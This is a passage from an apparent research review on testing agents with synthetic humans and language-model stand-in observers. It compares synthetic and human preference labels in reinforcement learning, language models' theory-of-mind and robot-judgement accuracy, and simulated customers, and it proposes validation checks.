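A last experiment shows how tests with people can resolve conflicting results from synthetic humans. An agent and its partner each chose one of two goals, and they scored only if their choices matched. One agent was trained for a partner who ignores its intentions, and another for a partner who tries to infer them. Each agent did better than the other with the kind of simulated partner it was trained for: 0.633 to 0.576 with the partner who ignores intentions, and 0.768 to 0.657 with the partner who infers them. A designer therefore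 couldn't choose between the agents from the simulations alone. When 400 people played with these two agents and three others, the agent trained for a partner who infers intentions did best, and its lead over the agent trained for the other kind of partner was significant ($p<0.0001$).

### Do synthetic and human answers train the same agent?

The most detailed comparison comes from Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a simulated two-legged body to stand, walk and run, using judgements about which of two clips was better. These came either from a crowd or from a synthetic teacher that always chose the clip with the higher total reward. In the crowd version, 50 people labelled each pair and the majority answer was used. People could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't tell.

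Labelling took place in ten rounds during the first 190,000 of 500,000 training steps. In the first round, the crowd and the synthetic teacher judged identical pairs, because the agents hadn't yet learned anything about their tasks. After that, each agent's behaviour depended on the labels it had received, so the pairs differed. The table gives agreement as the share of pairs with matching labels. The other figures are returns relative to those of an agent trained on the task's own reward, with the crowd-trained agent first:

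| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the first round | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Return after training on first-round labels only | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Average return during the labelling phase | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average return after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Agreement predicted performance poorly. Running had the lowest agreement but the smallest gap between the two agents after the first round. Metcalf and colleagues write that people's labels give better results early in training and synthetic labels give better results later. The later advantage of synthetic labels is clear, especially for standing. The early advantage of people's labels appears in the separate test of first-round labels but is almost absent from the averages for the whole labelling phase.

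Ties may explain the crowd's good start. Early clips show mostly aimless movement, and people often called them equal or were split. The synthetic teacher never declared a tie in the first round, so it expressed a firm preference even between clips that were nearly equal. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a teacher that allows ties can do better than one that always picks a winner.

The late gap is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. Their participants agreed more over time, but they could have agreed without noticing the details that mattered for the reward. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

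The scoring also favours the synthetic teacher, because the return uses the same reward as its labels. People may have had other ideas about what good standing looks like. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the agent they taught to walk sometimes had both feet off the ground, which means it was running, and the instructions had described walking. An independent score, such as ratings from new people, would help to distinguish bad labels from labels that reflect a different standard.

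### Other comparisons give mixed results

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports a much better result for people. Its agents learned from fixed recordings, so the labels couldn't change which behaviour appeared in later questions. On three simulated driving tasks, agents trained on labels from a crowd succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for synthetic labels and 70% for a carefully designed reward. Success is a fairer measure than the reward used to generate the synthetic labels. But each average covers only three training runs per task, and most of the advantage over synthetic labels came from a left turn, where crowd labels led to 70% success and synthetic labels to 52%.

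On the nine walking, running and hopping datasets, whether synthetic or human labels led to higher scores depended on the learning method. With one algorithm and a simple reward network, the average score was 74.8 with synthetic labels and 51.9 with human labels. With a transformer as the reward network, the same algorithm scored 63.3 with synthetic labels and 71.8 with human labels.

Researchers mostly use synthetic labels to choose between methods, so such reversals matter more than the average difference. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared its own reward model with two earlier ones. Its model did well with both human and synthetic labels, but the earlier ones did much worse with human labels. Synthetic labels alone would therefore have understated its advantage. The paper also found that the two kinds of labels often differed. In one example, a person noticed which way a four-legged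 robot was heading, but the scripted teacher missed it. The human labels came from the paper's researchers, who knew the tasks well and had designed one of the models, so they may not represent ordinary users.

In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did significantly worse with a scripted teacher than with human teachers, while two others gave similar results with both. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used ratings instead of comparisons. Its eight participants, unlike the simulated teacher, often gave different ratings to segments with similar returns, but agents trained on human and simulated ratings performed almost equally well.

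Based on these studies, synthetic labels are a reasonable choice for finding faults in a method or detecting a large improvement, but they are less suitable for ranking methods that perform similarly.

That conclusion concerns labels about how well an agent does its task, where the synthetic teacher has correct beliefs and uses the official reward. None of these studies trained matching agents, some on human expectation labels and others on synthetic ones. In an explicability experiment, the experimenter also has to guess what people wrongly believe, which could create another mismatch between human and synthetic labels. There is little reason to assume agreement would be higher than the 58% to 75% that Metcalf and colleagues found.

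The closest evidence comes from Kulkarni and colleagues, whose hand-written model predicted drivers' explicability ratings well. But the modeller had based it on the same drivers' answers, and an experimenter who invents the observer's beliefs has no such answers to work from.

### Checking a synthetic human before relying on it

A small pilot can show whether people hold the false belief. Shaheen and colleagues ran two, with 19 and 14 people, before their main trial. To pilot a synthetic human, the experimenter should describe the agent to people exactly as later participants will hear about it, then ask how likely various outcomes are. The observer who fears the edge is worth simulating if many people put the chance of a slip near one in three. If the answers fall into two distinct groups, the experiment needs two simulated observers.

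The pilot should also test the wording. Using the same pairs, one group can judge which behaviour is more expected and another which is better. If the answers match even where fear of a slip and personal taste should make them differ, the participants are probably not distinguishing the two questions. This is a concern because changing only the question had small and inconsistent effects in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments.

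Some ordinary quality checks would distort expectation labels. *Uni-RLHF* used worked examples and a filter that compared annotators' answers with experts', which raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Here, the same procedure could teach people what to expect and remove those who hold the false belief. Gong and Zhang excluded anyone who preferred a collision. That is sensible for preferences, but someone who knows that the road is icy may well expect a collision. A factual question, such as which car changed lane, is a safer test of attention.

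The next step is to compare people's answers with the synthetic human's on a fixed set of pairs. The set should include pairs on which an observer with correct beliefs would answer differently, because agreement on other pairs is not evidence of the false belief. It should also include pairs from early and late in training, since agreement changed between rounds in Metcalf and colleagues' study. Collecting 25 answers on each of 40 pairs, or 1,000 answers, would take 50 to 85 minutes of total answering time at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

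An experimenter should compare how often the synthetic human agrees with people to how often people agree with one another, rather than expect perfect agreement. If people answer like the fearful observer, who calls the detour more expected than a safe edge walk with probability 0.857, two of them would agree on this pair only 75% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports similar rates for language tasks, where labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time in one project and with the researchers 77% of the time in another.

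Cross-entropy makes better use of the answers because it also tests the synthetic human's confidence. If 85.7% of people name the detour, the fearful observer scores 0.41 on this pair, where lower is better. An observer with correct beliefs, who gives the detour a probability of 0.49, scores 0.71, which is slightly worse than giving both options equal probability. Ten independent answers would typically favour the fearful observer by about 20 to 1. The experimenter should adjust the beliefs and noise using one set of people and pairs, then calculate the final score on a different set.

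If the synthetic human passes, the experimenter can train one agent on its labels, one on people's labels and one on task reward alone. Using the same recorded pairs for both kinds of labels avoids the divergence in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment. New people should then watch all three agents in random order, without knowing how each was trained. They should rate how expected the behaviour was and how much they liked it separately, because the driving study did not separate those two judgements.

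The analysis has to compare the ratings each person gives to different agents, and there should be enough raters to detect a smaller effect than the pilot suggests. In the driving study, EPS scored 1.7 points higher than DRLHP. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half that size, an experimenter would need about 60 raters, assuming the same spread of ratings and a correlation of 0.5 between one person's ratings of two agents.

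If an agent trained on synthetic labels surprises the raters, the answers from the agreement check help to explain why. If the synthetic human predicted people's answers badly, the human model is the likely cause. If it predicted them well, the experimenter should look at how the agent learned from the labels, or at whether the raters' expectations changed as they watched.

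## Language models as stand-in observers

An experimenter who writes a human model decides what the observer believes, and can later check whether the agent learned it. Alternatively, the experimenter can describe a scene in words to a large language model and ask what a person watching would expect, without specifying that person's beliefs about the dynamics. The answer is an estimate of human judgement based on the text the model was trained on. It may be a good estimate, but there is no known belief behind it, so the experimenter can't check whether the agent recovered one.

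The score also has to change, because calculating the KL score requires the probability of every action and transition under the human's model, and a language model that answers "yes" or "the first one" doesn't give those probabilities. An experimenter can instead report how often the language model picks the agent's behaviour as more expected than a baseline agent's. That figure measures only agreement with the language model until someone compares its answers with people's.

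### Asking whether a plan is expected

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, had in mind a robot that checks its own plans by asking a language model how an observer would see them. Their prompts contain:

1. a description of the robot, its surroundings and its goal
2. anything the observer doesn't know or can't see
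3. a definition of the property in question, such as explicability
4. the robot's plan
5. a question, usually answered "yes" or "no", about whether the observer would find that the plan has this property

In one prompt, a robot has to cross a 4-by-4 grid. The observer, who doesn't know about some obstacles, expects it to go down and then right, but it goes right first. The prompt states the route she expects, so the language model only has to compare two routes. In another prompt, a robot called Fetch tucks in its arms and crouches before it picks up a block and drives off. The language model has to infer that someone unfamiliar with Fetch would think the crouching unnecessary. Only the second kind of prompt tests whether a language model can supply beliefs that the experimenter hasn't written down.

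Verma and colleagues wrote 20 such situations, one for each combination of five domains and four types of behaviour. Besides explicable, legible and predictable behaviour, they included obfuscatory behaviour, which hides the robot's goal. To validate the situations, they put them to 100 people, 20 for each domain. The table shows how often people gave the answer the researchers considered correct:

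| Behaviour | Average | Range across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 44% | 30–60% |
| Legible | 80% | 65–90% |
| Predictable | 83% | 75–90% |
| Obfuscatory | 75% | 55–90% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that people could answer correctly, citing an average of at least 69% in every domain. But people did worse than chance on explicability, which the averages don't show. One possible reason is that "explicable" ordinarily means "can be explained". Participants had just read about the obstacles, so they could explain the detour even though the prompt told them to imagine not knowing. Whatever the reason, the researchers' answers are a poor standard for what people expect. A language model that matched all five of those answers on explicability would agree with a randomly chosen participant only 44% of the time.

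The study tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now long out of date. On the plain prompts, GPT-4 did at least as well as GPT-3.5-turbo on every type of behaviour. Verma and colleagues compared distributions of answers with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and found a distance of 0.04 between GPT-4's answers and people's, and 0.30 between GPT-4's answers and the correct ones. If they coded each answer as right or wrong, the distance of 0.30 means that GPT-4 got 14 of the 20 situations right, a score that someone guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time. The distance of 0.04 would mean only that GPT-4 and people were right about equally often, possibly on different situations.

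### Small changes to the prompt

GPT-4 did much worse when the researchers altered the prompts. In one version they added details that shouldn't matter, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent", and accuracy fell for all four types of behaviour. In another they wrote that the observer couldn't see the robot and added "can't say" as an option. This was now the correct answer, but GPT-4 gave it in one situation out of 20.

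People handled similar changes better than language models did. Another 20 participants watched a video of the Fetch robot picking up a block and moving towards one of two goals. 90% called the behaviour legible, and 85% did when the robot had an unreadable label on it. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images answered questions about frames from the blurred video, sampled at four different rates. At three of the rates, it answered that it couldn't see the robot acting but still called the behaviour legible.

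A third test repeated each question ten times, and GPT-4 often switched between "yes" and "no". Verma and colleagues count this as a failure, but their main example used the most random setting available. Variation also isn't always a fault in a stand-in observer, since the synthetic human that calls the detour more expected with probability 0.857 would sometimes give a different answer when asked again. It would be better to test whether the language model's answers vary about as much as people's do.

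### Do newer models still fail?

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to someone. The classic test is a story in which an object moves while a character is away, and the question is where she will look for it. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories with the kinds of small changes that had defeated GPT-3, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The table adds up the scores, with half a point for partly correct answers:

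| Model | Questions that turn on an object in plain view (out of 4) | Other questions (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 0 | 7 |

Newer models handle most of these changes well, and reasoning seems to help, but the remaining failures matter for explicability. In one story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude labelled this a classic false-belief test and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although he would see the flower on the suitcase as soon as he came in. A language model that makes this mistake about a robot's observer will attribute to her a false belief that one glance would correct.

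De Haan and colleagues suggest that these questions require picturing the scene and are less trivial than they look. The scores can't show how often such errors would occur in a robot experiment, because there were so few stories and none were about robots. Rerunning Verma and colleagues' 20 situations on a current model would be cheap, but an experimenter should reword them first because the originals have been public since 2024.

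### Agreement with people about robots

Agreement between language models and people on how surprising behaviour is would be more direct evidence. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, gave language models the questions from three earlier user studies. In one study, people had rated how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were, and GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. In another, about what a robot should do after events such as an error, the correlation was 0.82.

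These correlations are strong, and surprise is close to the opposite of expectedness. But in the third study, no model predicted well how people's judgements of a behaviour changed when a robot did it instead of a human. That is a serious weakness in a stand-in for an observer whose expectations depend on what she thinks robots can do. The models also rated behaviour as more desirable than people did. If a model overrates every behaviour by the same amount, asking it to compare two behaviours instead of rating each one removes the bias.

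A comparison can't correct a language model's judgements if they run opposite to people's own. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the transcripts of 25 conversations between older adults and a robot. Each model answered as the robot, estimating how the person had felt. The estimates correlated with people's own ratings at up to 0.72 for enjoyment, but at −0.44 to −0.67 for how comfortable or strange the conversation felt. Lockwood and colleagues think the models mistook engagement for comfort.

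The models were also very consistent, with reliabilities of 0.82 or more (1 is perfect) for repeated ratings of the same conversation, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Their ratings varied less between conversations than people's did, with a standard deviation of 0.72 against 1.12. An outside observer's judgement may be easier to predict than a participant's feelings, and Lockwood and colleagues note that studies using outside observers report higher correlations. Still, it is a concern that strangeness is so close to what an explicability experiment needs to measure.

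### Language models as simulated customers

The largest comparisons with people come from a different use. Developers test customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced that customer with real people in τ-bench, a test with 165 airline and shopping tasks. They recruited 451 people and compared them with 31 language models dealing with the same agent. The table compares people's messages with those of one of the models, GPT-4o:

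| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers typically gave too much information at once and seldom complained, which made the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task success and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

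The ratings are closer to what a stand-in observer does. Compared with people's ratings, GPT-5.1's were higher by 18% of the scale for the agent's overall performance and by 55% of the scale for its human-likeness, but slightly lower for task completion. An observer that similarly overrated odd movements would make an agent look more explicable than it is.

Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't solve the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to people's, but its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This test used one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might still work.

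A simulator can also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues used 18 shopping tasks from the same benchmark, chosen so that an agent succeeded half the time on average with a simulated customer. With real customers in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and real success, measured at each level of difficulty and then averaged, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

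Some of that gap comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They used the same five simulated runs per task both to measure difficulty and as the simulator's results. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so the hardest group will tend to look harder than it is. This can't easily explain the difference between the two groups of speakers, because both did the same pool of tasks. Seshadri and colleagues also found that, on the full set of shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

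Playing a customer takes more skills than judging which of two movements is more expected, so these figures don't apply directly, but the biases are still worth testing for. Too little variety in a simulator's answers would be particularly misleading where half the observers fear the edge path and half know it is safe, because the simulator might always give one answer and hide the disagreement.

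### When a language model is worth using

Language models are most useful for pilot studies. Wachowiak and colleagues spent about $15 on OpenAI's models to rerun studies that had involved 551 participants. At that price, an experimenter can try many wordings and scenes before recruiting anyone, and drop those that are ambiguous even to a language model. She can also prompt the model to answer as different personas, such as an engineer and someone who has never seen a robot. Because persona prompts can be very inaccurate, their answers are better used as a list of possible disagreements than as an estimate of how common each view is.

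The case for using a language model as a stand-in observer is strongest where nobody can write a belief model. A modeller can state what an observer believes about ice on a small grid, but not everything an observer believes about how a household robot handles wet plates. A language model can at least give an answer when asked about those beliefs. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating AI assistants.

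Where a belief model is feasible, the experimenter can combine the two methods. She can ask a language model what a newcomer might misunderstand about the robot, check the suggestions with a few people, and write the common misunderstandings into a synthetic human. The experiment then has a known answer again, and the false beliefs no longer come only from her imagination.

A language model is a poor choice for testing whether a learning method works at all. If the agent fails to match the model's answers, the experimenter can't tell whether the method failed or the answers were inconsistent. She also can't separate answering errors from false beliefs, which she could do with a program she wrote. Nor can she assume a typical error rate, because the rates Li and colleagues found for vision-language models varied too much between control tasks.

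### Checks on a language-model observer

The experimenter should start by testing the model with changes to the prompts. Some changes should alter the answer. In the two-path task, telling the model that the observer knows the ground is firm should make the edge path more expected, and hiding the agent from her should make the model decline to answer. Other changes, such as the agent's colour or the order of the two segments, should have no effect. Both kinds are necessary, because a model that always gives the same answer passes every test with irrelevant changes. The experimenter should report how often the model responded wrongly to each kind of change.

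Next, the experimenter should check whether the model's answers agree with those of a human sample on the same questions. The standard should be people's own answers, since Verma and colleagues' participants so often rejected the supposedly correct ones. The experimenter should compare answers question by question, and separately for groups likely to differ, such as people with and without experience of robots. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

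A language model can get a good agreement score and still have serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately spoiled a simulated user in ten ways, for example by changing its goal or telling it to approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults, and none detected a simulator that favoured one agent. The researchers' own measures caught all ten, but the test favoured them because the researchers had designed both the faults and the measures. An experimenter can use the same method by telling the language model to label everything one agent does as "expected". If the agreement score barely drops, it wouldn't reveal accidental favouritism either.

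Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The one from SimulatorArena came closest to a reference ranking of the agents, but a different one was most faithful to individual users. A language model used to judge explicability might therefore rank agents correctly and still be wrong about why people find a movement odd.

Finally, one language model should provide the labels and a different one should score the agent. Otherwise the agent can score well by learning the first model's quirks, the same circularity that affects a written human model. But using a second model removes only the errors that the two don't share. All five models in Lockwood and colleagues' study, from two companies, got comfort backwards, so checking one against another would not have revealed the mistake. Agreement between language models justifies a test with people, whose ratings should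 decide any claim about what people expect.

The experimenter should also record the exact model versions and save every prompt and answer. A written synthetic human can be run again years later, but companies withdraw language models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but it was retired in October 2025.
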